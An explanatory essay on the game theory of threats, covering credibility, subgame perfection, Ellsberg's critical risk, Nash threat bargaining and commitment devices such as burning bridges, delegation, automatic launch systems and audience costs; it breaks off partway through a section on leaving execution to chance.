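# Threats, commitment and the incentive to carry threats out

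## What a threat is and why carrying it out is a puzzle

A threat is a plan to harm someone if they refuse a demand, where carrying out the plan also leaves the agent who made it worse off. Workers who threaten to strike will lose wages if they walk out. A shop that threatens a price war will have to sell at low prices too, and a blackmailer who publishes a secret can no longer be paid to keep it. The threatener is the agent who makes the threat, the target is the agent who receives it, and execution means doing the harm after the target has refused.

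Threats are a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Much of the later theory of threats builds on *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960). Schelling complained that deterrence, by then central to American strategy, had less scientific literature than smog or elementary-school reading. He was interested in potential force, meaning what an agent can gain from being able to do harm, preferably without doing any.

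### The standard example

Suppose a threatener demands something worth 40 to itself and 40 to the target. The threatener can carry out harm that would lower the target's payoff by 100 and its own by 10. These numbers are invented. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for an agent, counting everything the agent cares about, so a threatener that valued revenge would need different numbers. Each pair below gives the threatener's payoff first and the target's second.

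```
Threatener
├─ makes no threat ................... (0, 0)
└─ makes the threat
   Target
   ├─ complies ....................... (40, -40)
   └─ refuses
      Threatener
      ├─ does not execute ............ (0, 0)
      └─ executes .................... (-10, -100)
```

This is a game tree. The two agents are its players, and each fork is a decision by one of them. A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player would choose at each of their forks, even the forks that play never reaches.

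In the first case, nobody has made a commitment, meaning a step that binds a later choice or changes its payoffs. Game theorists solve such a tree by backward induction, which starts from the last decision. If the target has refused, the threatener gets -10 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it, so it drops it. The target can work this out in advance. It would lose 40 by complying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener therefore gets 0 whether it makes the threat or stays silent, and the result is (0, 0).

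The threat would work under a weaker standard of rational play, Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In one such equilibrium, the threatener's strategy is "make the threat, and execute if the target refuses", and the target's is "comply". The threatener gets 40, the most it can get in this game, so it can't gain by changing. The target gets -40 and would get -100 if it refused, so it can't gain either. Yet the threatener would abandon its plan to execute if the target did refuse. The plan doesn't lower the threatener's payoff here because the target complies and the threatener never has to carry it out.

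The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard in 1965. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is any part of the tree that starts at one decision and contains everything after it. The subgame after a refusal contains only the threatener's choice of whether to carry out the threat, and doing so leaves the threatener 10 worse off. This rules out the equilibrium in which the target complies, leaving the one in which the target refuses and the threatener does not carry out the threat. The result assumes that the target knows the threatener's payoffs and trusts it to act on them, which are strong assumptions for most real threats.

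The outcome changes if the threatener binds itself to execute the threat upon refusal, and the target sees this before replying. *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* (Klein and O'Flaherty, 1993) formalized Schelling's idea. *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions* (van Rooij and Franke, 2012) draws on that work and describes commitment as pruning the game tree, because a binding public announcement removes some of the speaker's own later options. Here it removes the branch "does not execute", so the target chooses between -40 and -100 and complies, giving (40, -40). A penalty above 10 for failing to execute would also be enough, since backing down would then be worse for the threatener than carrying out the harm. Either way, the threatener gains 40 by making one of its own options unavailable or unattractive.

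Van Rooij and Franke list three requirements for a threat that a rational speaker would make. It must be efficacious, meaning that the target prefers complying unharmed to refusing and being harmed. The standard example meets this requirement because the target gets -40 from complying and -100 from refusing and being harmed. The threat must also be beneficial, meaning that for the threatener the prospect of compliance outweighs the risk of having to punish. Finally, it must be credible, meaning that the target has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out after a refusal. Without commitment, the standard example meets the first two requirements but is not credible.

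A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. In the example the target is hurt more, but the solution doesn't depend on that. If carrying out the threat lowered the committed threatener's payoff by 1,000 instead of 10, the target would still be comparing -40 with -100. Schelling's illustration is a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one, a threat that may well succeed if the other driver believes it. In his lectures *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) also rejects the common claim that a credible threat has to hurt the opponent more. But when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener badly, the commitment is harder to believe and a failed threat does the threatener more harm.

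The target can also commit itself. Suppose that before any threat it visibly binds itself to refuse, which removes the "complies" branch. A threatener who then commits to carrying out the threat is certain to get -10, while one who makes an empty threat or says nothing gets 0. The threatener has no reason to threaten, and the result is (0, 0) again, but this time its ability to bind itself would not have helped. As Schelling puts it, a committed threat against a committed target can only make the mutual disaster certain.

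Obstinacy protects the target only if the threatener sees it before binding itself. If each side binds itself without noticing that the other has done so, the payoffs are (-10, -100), the worst in the tree for both.

### Promises, warnings and unconditional moves

People use "threat" for several things that work differently. Schelling reserves the word for a declaration that one will do something if a certain event occurs, even though one would plainly prefer not to do it if that event occurred. The threatener has no incentive to do the harm either before or after the other party refuses to comply.

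The plan also has to be conditional, so that what the threatener does depends on what the target does. In the standard example, if the agent committed unconditionally to doing the harm, the target would have no reason to comply, since it would lose the 100 anyway and handing over the 40 would only add to the loss. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) illustrates the difference between unconditional commitments and threats with a small game. The target chooses top or bottom, and the threatener then chooses left or right. With the threatener's payoff first, as before, top gives (2, 2) if the threatener goes left and (0, 0) if it goes right, while bottom gives (3, 1) with left and (1, 3) with right.

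Left is better for the threatener in both rows, so without commitment it plays left, the target picks top, and each gets 2. An unconditional commitment to left changes nothing. If the threatener commits unconditionally to right, the target picks bottom and the threatener gets 1. But if the threatener can commit to answering top with right and bottom with left, the target gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it picks bottom and the threatener gets 3.

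A promise is also a commitment to act against one's later interest, but in a way the other side welcomes. Schelling thinks it is best defined as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. Van Rooij and Franke, following work on speech acts, also stress the difference this implies between promises and threats: someone who has earned a reward can insist on it, but nobody who has defied a threat will insist on being punished. Promisers have to act against their interest when the promise succeeds, because they then owe the reward, whereas threateners have to do so when the threat fails. Promising more than the other side required is therefore wasteful, but threatening more than necessary may do the threatener no harm, as long as the target believes the threat and complies.

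Most threats include a promise not to harm the target if it gives in. In the standard example, the threatener has no reason to break this promise, because it would lose 10 and gain nothing by harming a target who had complied. One of Schelling's games can be read as a case where the threatener does have a reason to break it. If the target refuses, the threatener can do nothing, for payoffs of (2, 5) with its own listed first, or punish, for (1, 1). If the target complies, the threatener can treat it decently, for (4, 4), or exploit it, for (5, 0). A commitment to punish refusal is useless by itself, because the target would get 1 by refusing and being punished but 0 by complying, since the threatener would then prefer 5 to 4. The threat works only if the threatener can also commit to decent treatment, which makes compliance worth 4 to the target.

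A warning involves no commitment. When a householder tells a trespasser that she will call the police, Schelling calls that a warning, because she would have every reason to do it. Telling him that she will shoot is a threat. In *Is that a threat?*, a paper in the philosophy of language, Schiller says that a warning gives someone information about the game they are already in, while a threat is an attempt to change the game. In his example, Wedge and Biggs have one slice of pizza between them. Wedge is threatening Biggs when she tells him that she will punch him if he takes it. If Luke, a bystander, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke is warning him, although Biggs learns the same thing from both.

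Schiller's and Schelling's accounts differ slightly. Schiller allows that a threat may be credible because the speaker is a sadist who would enjoy the harm, but by Schelling's definition a sadist who honestly states his preferences is giving a warning rather than a threat. Schelling's definition is more useful for the puzzle of why threats are carried out, because it excludes the sadist, who wants to do the harm anyway. Schelling also sees that threatening and warning can be parts of one procedure. The threatener first changes its own incentives by committing itself, and what it then tells the target is, in effect, a warning.

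Whether a statement is a threat depends very little on its wording. Schiller imagines friends choosing a film, one of whom says that maybe he'll just go home. The others don't want him to, and he probably doesn't either. His sentence contains no "if", but the others understand the condition. A medieval torturer who tells a prisoner what is about to happen may sound far more menacing, but he is not making a threat in this sense, because the prisoner can do nothing to prevent it.

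Deterrence is using a threat to keep a target from doing something, and compellence is using one to make a target do something, as with the demand for 40. Slantchev points out that both threats and promises can serve either purpose.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

Whether a statement is a threat thus depends on what its speaker would have done anyway, which can be hard to establish. Suppose a lender tells a borrower in arrears to pay or lose the house. The house is worth more to the lender than an unpaid loan, so it would repossess whether or not it expected the announcement to have any effect, which makes the announcement a warning. In the standard example, the threatener's payoff from acting would be +10 instead of -10. By backward induction, the lender would repossess after a refusal, so the borrower pays and the lender needs no commitment. A blackmailer who says "pay or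 I publish" uses much the same words, but gains nothing by publishing and risks prison, so the payoff stays at -10. If the victim had been impossible to reach, the blackmailer would not have published the photographs.

Schelling finds the same structure in *Measure for Measure*. Angelo holds a prisoner whom he intends to put to death. He could also torture the man, but has no reason to until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother and Angelo wants something from her. Her arrival makes things worse, because the possibility of torture is now valuable to Angelo, though the torture itself still is not. The case suggests a rough test for the baseline, which is whether the agent would do the harm if it couldn't communicate with anyone who minded.

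The test runs into trouble when agents alter their own incentives. A threatener who has staked 50 on carrying out the harm prefers to carry it out once the target refuses, so if the comparison starts after the stake, every well-committed threat counts as a warning. It seems more sensible to start the comparison before the agent took any step meant to influence the target, but then the answer depends on motives, which outsiders often cannot see. A lender who repossesses at a small loss so that other borrowers will pay on time is hard to classify, because it would do so even if it had never communicated with this borrower, yet its reason is still the effect on somebody's behaviour. Schiller has similar trouble with a sign that reads "Trespassers will be shot", and leaves the question open. A target who wants to refuse threats and go on dealing with honest creditors will have to draw a line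 somewhere among such cases.

A threat can also fail because carrying it out is profitable. A lender who has been paid no longer has a reason to repossess. But suppose the blackmailer could sell the photographs to a newspaper for a net gain of 10. After taking the 40, it could sell them as well and finish with 50, and a victim who sees this will not pay. The blackmailer now has to make its promise of restraint believable, and a commitment to publish would not help. Shavell and Spier (1995), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, find that such a threatener can be held back by the expectation of further payments, which it would lose by acting.

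### The cost of a failed threat

The hard case is a blackmailer who gains nothing by publishing. If the victim pays, the blackmailer collects 40 and doesn't publish. If the victim refuses, publishing would leave the blackmailer 10 worse off and the victim 100 worse off, and the blackmailer still wouldn't get the 40, so neither wants it to happen. Schelling notes that after a refusal both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, though they may disagree about how and may be unable to do it together.

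Yet the victim's decision to pay depended on expecting the threatener to carry out the threat if it refused. A victim who knows the threatener would then reconsider will refuse, as backward induction showed. A threatener who would not reconsider must be prepared to carry out the threat after a refusal, even though doing so would leave both sides worse off for nothing. As Schelling wrote, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." A threatener whose threat succeeds loses only the resources it used to prepare, but success depends on what the threatener would do if the victim refused.

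## How much a threat can extract

A blackmailer's victim rarely knows whether the blackmailer would publish. The most the blackmailer can get depends on how likely the victim thinks publication is.

### The target's critical risk

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture by the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg, describes a simple form of the problem. The threatener must make the threat plausible enough to make the victim comply, and how plausible it must be depends on the payoffs.

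In the standard example, let q be the probability that the target gives to execution after a refusal. Refusing costs the target 100 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is -100q. Complying gives it -40 for certain. The two are equal when q is 0.4, so the target complies if it puts execution at 0.4 or more. (At exactly 0.4 it is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it complies.) In general:

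```
critical risk = (R - C) / (R - X)

R = target's payoff if it refuses and the threatener does nothing
C = target's payoff if it complies
X = target's payoff if it refuses and the threatener executes
```

The numerator is what the target loses by complying, here 40, and the denominator is what it loses if the threat is carried out, here 100. The term "critical risk" appears in Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a paper on nuclear deterrence. Ellsberg noted there that averaging payoffs in this way requires them to reflect how an agent ranks gambles, not only how it ranks sure outcomes. Losing twice as much money can be much more than twice as bad, so dollar amounts can't always be used directly in the formula.

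Rearranging the formula gives the largest demand that a target will meet. A target that thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the threat will be carried out will pay up to 60 to avoid a harm of 100, and one that is certain of it will pay up to 100. This assumes that paying guarantees safety. If the target thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the threatener will harm it even after it pays, paying only reduces the risk from 0.6 to 0.3, so it will pay at most 30.

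Besides making execution look more likely, the threatener can lower the critical risk, either by increasing the harm or by reducing what the target loses by complying. Increasing the harm to 200 would lower the critical risk to 0.2, as would paying the target 20 if it complies. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration combined a threat with a concession by giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

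Ellsberg took part on the American side in that crisis and in the escalation against North Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, where similar pressure failed. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) used critical risk to explain the difference. The Soviet leaders could remove their missiles from Cuba without endangering their regime, and an American attack could have destroyed the missiles anyway. North Vietnam's leaders had much more to lose by complying, so they had to be much surer that the United States would carry out its ultimate threats before they would consider yielding. Those threats were also less credible than the ones of 1962, and the United States could do very little about either problem. This explanation seems plausible, but Ellsberg argued from the stakes on each side and did not measure the probabilities. After the event, it is easy to conclude that whoever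 refused must have had a high critical risk.

Threatening more harm doesn't always help the threatener. In the 1960 paper, the Soviet Union chooses between waiting, at the risk of an American nuclear attack, and attacking first. Its critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which it would be indifferent between the two. Ellsberg considered a plan to put vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union, but would do little to make a Soviet first strike less attractive, because the Soviet Union could destroy them on the ground. The Soviet critical risk would fall, and even an ambiguous warning of an American attack might then make striking first look better than waiting.

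The same thing can happen to a blackmailer. Suppose the target in the standard example could also disable the threatener at a sure cost of 30. Once the target thought the probability of execution was above 0.3, it would disable the threatener instead of paying the 40. A threat can't extract more than the cost of the target's cheapest other way of escaping it.

### When a binding threat is worth making

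The threatener has a calculation of its own. Suppose it can bind itself to execute, and let p be the probability that the target complies. The threat brings in 40 with probability p and loses 10 with probability 1 - p, for an average of 50p - 10. Making no threat gives 0. A binding threat therefore pays only if compliance is more likely than 0.2. In general:

```
break-even probability = (N - E) / (G - E)

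N = threatener's payoff if it makes no threat
G = threatener's payoff if the target complies
E = threatener's payoff if it executes
```

An empty threat has no such threshold in this example because the threatener loses nothing if it fails. That gives targets one reason to doubt it.

The 0.4 threshold applies to the target's estimate that the threatener will carry out the threat, and the 0.2 threshold to the threatener's estimate that the target will comply. If the target puts execution at 0.3 while the threatener puts compliance at 0.5, the threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and they end up at (-10, -100), though each chose the best option given its beliefs. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, Powell (1987) gave critical risk a firmer basis by modelling a nuclear crisis as a bargaining game with incomplete information.

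Changing the size of the demand moves the thresholds in opposite directions. The table is based on a fixed harm of (-10, -100) and the assumption that the threatener gains as much as the target gives up.

| Demand | Target's critical risk | Threatener's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A threatener that demands 90 needs to succeed only slightly more than one time in ten, but the target will comply only if it is almost sure that the threatener will carry out the threat. If the threatener knows how likely the target thinks this is, it can demand the most the target will accept. If it doesn't know the target's losses or beliefs, it has to weigh a larger demand against a higher chance of refusal. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* treats this trade-off as the central problem for states that threaten war.

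Targets can also raise the threatener's threshold by preparing to retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay on making extortion less attractive, has an example that fits both formulas. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has a button that would cost him $10,000 and her $500. Bob's critical risk is 0.1, and Alice's break-even probability is one third. Suppose Bob now gets a button that would cost Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this is equivalent to a single button that costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Bob's critical risk falls a little, to about 0.09, because a fight would now be worse for him too. Alice's break-even probability rises to about 0.71, so she would need to be much more confident that Bob would give in before binding herself. But Bob's button protects him only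 if Alice believes he would press it, so he has the same credibility problem as Alice.

### The best rule to commit to

A threatener with several possible responses also has to decide what to threaten. Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best conditional commitment, meaning a commitment to a rule that says how one will respond to each thing the other side might do. The threatener commits to the rule, the target sees it and chooses an action, and the threatener responds as the rule requires. To find the best rule, the threatener goes through these steps:

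1. Pick the outcome of the game that is best for the threatener, and promise the response that produces it if the target does its part.
2. For every other action open to the target, find the response that would leave the target worst off, and threaten that.
3. Check that the target would get at least as much by doing its part as by taking any of the other actions. If it would, commit to the rule.
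4. If it would not, take the threatener's next best outcome and build a new rule for it in the same way.

Their small game, used earlier to show what a conditional threat can do, also illustrates the procedure. The column player makes the threat, and its payoff comes first.

| | Threatener goes left | Threatener goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Target picks top** | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| **Target picks bottom** | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

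The threatener's best outcome is bottom left, where it gets 3. It therefore promises to play left if the target plays bottom, and threatens to play right if the target plays top, the target's only other action. The target would get 1 from bottom and 0 from top, so it plays bottom and the threatener gets 3.

The check would fail if the target got 1.5 instead of 0 at top right. The target would then get at least 1.5 after top, which is more than the 1 it gets at bottom left, so no threat could make it choose bottom. The threatener would have to turn to its next best outcome, the (2, 2) at top left. It would promise left after top and threaten left after bottom, which would hold the target to 1. The target would choose top, and each would get 2.

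The payoff that the target can guarantee itself, however the threatener responds, therefore limits what the threatener can extract. In the original game, the target can guarantee itself 1 by choosing bottom, and it gets only 1. The threatener can obtain any outcome that gives the target at least its guaranteed payoff, so it chooses the one that is best for itself.

The procedure leaves out how much carrying out the punishment would hurt the threatener. This doesn't matter as long as the target complies. But if the target might refuse by mistake or because they don't believe the threat, the threatener would have a reason to choose the mildest threat that still works.

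A threatener can gain more by responding to the target's choice than by being unpredictable alone. Suppose the threatener could commit only to going left with a fixed probability, whatever the target does. At a probability of 0.75, the target would get 1.5 from either row. If the target then picks bottom, the threatener averages 2.5, the most it can get this way according to Harrenstein and colleagues.

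The same researchers also asked whether it is better to commit early or late. With unconditional commitments, going first can be bad. For example, a player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to paper. But they prove that with conditional commitments, committing first in a two-player game never leaves a player worse off than committing second. This is because a player who commits first always secures at least its own guaranteed payoff. Any outcome you would reach by committing second therefore gives the other player at least its guaranteed payoff, so you could also have obtained that outcome by committing first.

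In the game above, each side gets 1 more by committing first than it does if the other side commits first. When the threatener commits first, the result is (3, 1). When the target commits first, the best it can do is (2, 2). It would prefer the 3 at bottom right, but the threatener would get only 1 there and can guarantee itself 2 by going left.

The result fails with three players. A player can do better if an ally who is better placed to make a threat commits first in his place. In the counterexample, one outcome gives Row and Mat 2 each and Col 1, and another gives Col 2 and Row and Mat 1 each. If Mat has to commit first, no commitment he can make stops Col from enforcing the second outcome. If Row commits first and Mat last, Row can threaten Col effectively, and both Row and Mat get 2.

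Harrenstein and colleagues call a set of commitments an extortion if each player's commitment is optimal given those already made. They prove that every game has an extortion whose outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. If an extortion leads to an inefficient outcome, the players can keep the same threats and promise each other a better outcome instead, and the threats will still deter. An efficient outcome need not be fair. In the example, (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) are all efficient.

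### When both sides can threaten

In the cases so far, only one side could make threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to cases where threats on both sides matter. Each side first chooses a threat, the strategy it will have to follow if they fail to agree. They then bargain, knowing both threats. The threats determine what each side would get without an agreement, and this affects the terms even though neither side carries out its threat.

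Nash derived his solution both from general properties that a solution ought to have and from a model of the negotiation itself. He had already used both approaches in a paper with the same title (Nash 1950). For given threats, the two sides settle on the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the no-agreement payoffs.

The mathematics becomes simple if payoffs are transferable, meaning that the players can pay each other and that each unit is worth as much to the one who receives it as to the one who pays. They will then do whatever makes their joint payoff as large as possible, and split equally what they gain by agreeing. Call the largest joint payoff M, and suppose that without agreement the threatener would get a and the target b. The threatener ends up with

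```
a + (M - a - b)/2  =  M/2 + (a - b)/2
```

No threat can change M. The threatener therefore chooses its threat to make the difference a - b as large as possible, and the target chooses its own to make it as small as possible. This contest is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses, and its value V is the difference that the threatener can guarantee and the target can hold it to, if necessary by choosing at random. The agreement gives

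```
threatener:  M/2 + V/2
target:      M/2 - V/2
```

The largest joint payoff in Harrenstein and colleagues' game is 4. Each cell of the difference game contains the threatener's payoff minus the target's.

| | Threatener goes left | Threatener goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Target picks top** | 0 | 0 |
| **Target picks bottom** | 2 | -2 |

The threatener can keep the difference at 0 or above by going left, and the target can keep it at 0 or below by picking top. So V is 0, and each side gets 2. The threatener loses the extra 1 it could get when only it could commit to a rule. Its threat to answer top with right would take 2 from each side, and equal harm to both doesn't improve either side's bargaining position.

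The formula also gives the payment in the standard example if the two bargain over it, instead of the threatener demanding a fixed 40. The threatener can do the harm of (-10, -100), and the target is assumed to be unable to do anything in return. A payment only moves value from one to the other, so M is 0. Executing the threat would create a difference of -10 - (-100) = 90, so V is 90 and the target pays 45. A threatener that could bind itself both to the harm and to a take-it-or-leave-it demand could get as much as 100. A target that had visibly bound itself to refuse would pay nothing.

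Schelling and Slantchev deny that a threat has to hurt the target more than the threatener, while *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists greater harm to the target among the conditions for extortion to work well. The disagreement comes down to what the threatener can commit to. In Nash's model, it commits to the harm but not to a demand, so the target can still haggle, and the threatener's own expected loss reduces what it can extract. If the threatener would lose 1,000 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat, Nash's formula gives it nothing, because carrying it out would make the difference -900 and the threatener does better by threatening no harm. A threatener committed to a fixed demand of 40 as well could still collect it.

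The economist John Harsanyi extended the idea of optimal, or "rational", threats to games with any number of players by modifying a solution due to Lloyd Shapley. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) prefer Harsanyi's version in *Cooperative strategic games*. With two players, Shapley's original method starts from what each side can guarantee itself on its own. In the standard example that is 0 for the threatener and -100 for the target, so an equal split of the gain from agreeing makes the target pay 50. The target would still pay 50 if inflicting the harm cost the threatener 1,000. Harsanyi's method uses the difference game, so the target pays 45 in the standard example and 0 if the harm costs the threatener 1,000.

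Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, found that the solutions of Nash, Selten and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa coincide when payoffs are transferable. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) add Harsanyi's solution. They call the common solution the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, because every two-player game with transferable payoffs splits into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both players always receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same outcome. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, the cell (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) and (1, -1). The coco value is the best outcome of the cooperative part plus the value of the competitive part.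 In the example game, this is (2, 2) plus (0, 0), which gives (2, 2), the same answer as before.

### What the models leave out

A serious objection is that these models assume threats are binding, so they can't explain why anyone carries one out. In Harrenstein and colleagues' model, the threatener checks in advance that the target will comply, and in Nash's, the bargainers always agree, so the threatened harm never happens in either. Ellsberg's calculation allows for refusals, but it takes as given the target's estimate of how likely the threat is to be carried out.

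Harrenstein and colleagues treat commitments as absolutely binding, and they have the players commit in a fixed order because two conditional commitments made at the same time can contradict each other. They concede that this may be implausible in some situations, but argue that it is better to understand the ideal case before tackling the complications. They also suggest that the mere possibility of going back on a commitment would ruin its credibility. This seems too strong, since Ellsberg calculated that a target facing the standard threat should still comply if it thinks there is an even chance that the threatener will back down.

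Kohlberg and Neyman defend the models as a way to estimate in advance how players would divide their joint payoff, which they consider useful for studying payments that people make under open or unspoken threats. They admit that economists have rarely applied this kind of solution, partly, they say, because the earlier definition was hard to compute for more than two players. Their defence is reasonable for estimating how much a threat is worth to someone who can commit to carrying it out, but the models can't be used to estimate how often threats end in harm, because in these models they never do.

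Ellsberg made a more modest claim for his own framework in 1960: "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions". He thought policymakers who rejected such frameworks as too simple usually relied on cruder ones they hadn't written down. Ten years later, after Vietnam, he had come to think that the existing theory of coercion left out so much of what mattered to officials that its relevance to other crises was limited and suspect.

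Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend Nash's reasoning to games that the same two players repeat indefinitely and in which they can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. A blackmailer who will meet his victim only once lacks this advantage, so he gets the 45 in Nash's formula only if he can bind himself to publish and the victim can see that he has done so.

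## How a threatener becomes bound to execute

Slantchev points out in *Military Threats* that a threatener can convince its target without being bound to carry out the threat, or be bound without convincing the target. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, he would have backed down if France had resisted, but the French thought he would probably fight. In 1939 Britain and France were prepared to fight, but Hitler did not know it, and war broke out anyway.

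A commitment device can take away the option of backing down, make backing down worse for the threatener than carrying out the threat, or give the decision to someone else.

### Removing the way out

In 1519 some of Hernán Cortés's men wanted to abandon the conquest of Mexico and sail back to Cuba. Cortés ordered nine of his twelve ships run aground and stripped, which left the men little choice but to follow him inland. Theorists call this burning bridges. An enemy can easily verify it by seeing that an army has no ships.

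Burning bridges can fail because another way out remains. The German army surrounded at Stalingrad could not retreat and held out longer than one might have expected, but it could still surrender and eventually did. Burning bridges may also fail because the enemy doesn't notice the commitment and attacks an army that now has to fight.

Political leaders seem to avoid burning bridges. Slantchev cites Snyder and Diesing, who studied international crises and expected to find many cases because theorists had written so much about the tactic, but found no clear one. Leaders in a crisis usually want to keep their options open, even when giving one up would help them bargain. The tactic therefore illustrates commitment well but probably explains few threats between states.

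Cortés committed his army to fighting by destroying its ships, so that it couldn't leave. A blackmailer can't commit himself the same way, because if he does nothing, the material stays unpublished. He has to make doing nothing worse for himself than publishing, or arrange for the material to be published without further action from him.

### Contracts and forfeits

Suppose the blackmailer deposits 15 with a third party and agrees to lose it if the victim refuses and he doesn't publish. Backing down would cost him 15 and publishing would cost him 10, so he would publish. The victim can verify the arrangement by reading the contract and checking that the money is there.

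The third party may release the blackmailer from the contract, which weakens the commitment. The third party gets nothing if he publishes, so both of them do better if he pays it 5 to cancel the contract. The victim, who stands to lose 100, would gladly contribute too. A victim who expects the contract to be cancelled will refuse the blackmailer's demand. The forfeit therefore binds the blackmailer only if the third party can't release him or has its own reasons not to. He also can't rely on a court, since courts don't enforce contracts to commit extortion.

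### Delegation

A threatener can also hand the decision to an agent with different interests. In the standard example, an agent who would gain even one unit of payoff by doing the harm will do it after a refusal, although the threatener would not. To judge the threat, the target needs to know what the agent wants and whether the threatener can take the decision back.

If the agent gains by doing the harm whether or not the target complies, the target has no reason to comply, because complying doesn't make it safe. The threatener therefore needs an agent who gains from doing the harm only after a refusal. The target may also be able to bribe the agent.

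Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, discuss governments that let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons. This raises the risk that an officer will launch when the leaders would not, which can make a nuclear threat more credible, but only if the other side knows about the delegation. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Slantchev, Soviet commanders on the island had tactical nuclear weapons they could have used against an American invasion. The Kennedy administration didn't know this, so the arrangement made nuclear war more likely without helping to deter an invasion.

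### Automatic mechanisms

A machine can carry out a threat without needing an incentive to do so. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, so the final decision was still left to a person.

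Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a fully automatic system would make nuclear threats more credible, because a computer would carry out the threat regardless of the damage from a nuclear war unless someone programmed it to take that damage into account. They tested this with survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. All three studies gave at least some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Answers to a hypothetical scenario are also weak evidence about what a government would do in a crisis. A real government facing such a threat would have to consider whether the threatener could switch the system off, since the threatener would have a strong incentive to do so if its demand were refused.

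An automatic system can carry out a threat even when nobody has defied it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the warning on. A machine that launched on such a warning would have started a war by mistake. Attackers might also hack an automatic system. If it is kept secret, it cannot deter anyone, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it.

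*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that delegating to software could make it easier in general for threateners to bind themselves to carry out their threats. This would depend on whether the target can check what the software will do, which is easiest if programs can read each other's code, and on whether the owner can change the software after the target refuses.

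### Costs before an audience

The political scientist James Fearon (1994) proposed that leaders can bind themselves by making threats in public. A leader who threatens and then backs down looks weak or incompetent to voters and may lose office. This loss is called an audience cost. In the standard example, an audience cost above 10 would bind the threatener. A foreign government can hear the threat but has to judge for itself how much the leader would suffer by abandoning it.

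Audience costs have an advantage over spending money to look determined. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, point out that money spent in advance is gone whatever happens, whereas leaders incur audience costs only if someone defies them and they back down. Leaders who are defied can therefore avoid these costs by carrying out the threat.

Researchers disagree about how large these audience costs are. In survey experiments, Tomz (2007) found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and backed down than of one who stayed out of the conflict. Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked at actual crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* and were much more sceptical. They argued that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. Sawada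 and colleagues conclude from this literature that there is more evidence that audience costs exist than that they are usually large enough to bind anyone.

An audience cost binds the threatener only if it is large enough. With an audience cost of 5, the threatener in the standard example would still back down, because losing 5 is better than losing 10. Making the threat public would only have increased its loss from backing down. Sawada and colleagues study a defender who threatens to fight if a challenger attacks, and who may or may not be willing to fight. They find that the ability to create a somewhat larger audience cost can leave the defender worse off on average. If the cost is still too small to discourage bluffing, unwilling defenders bluff anyway and lose more when a challenger attacks despite the threat.

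Audience costs can also make war more likely in two ways. If they are small, challengers suspect a bluff and sometimes attack a defender who does fight. Large audience costs may commit a defender to fight when it would otherwise have given way, which leads to war if the challenger was going to attack regardless.

### Leaving execution to chance

In the standard example, the threatener only needs to execute with probability 0.4, the target's critical risk, rather than with certainty. Suppose the threatener sets up a device that executes the threat with that probability after a refusal. Execution loses the threatener 10, so the expected loss from a refusal falls from 10 to 4. The threat is then worth making if the probability that the target will comply is above 4/44, or about 0.09, rather than above 0.2.

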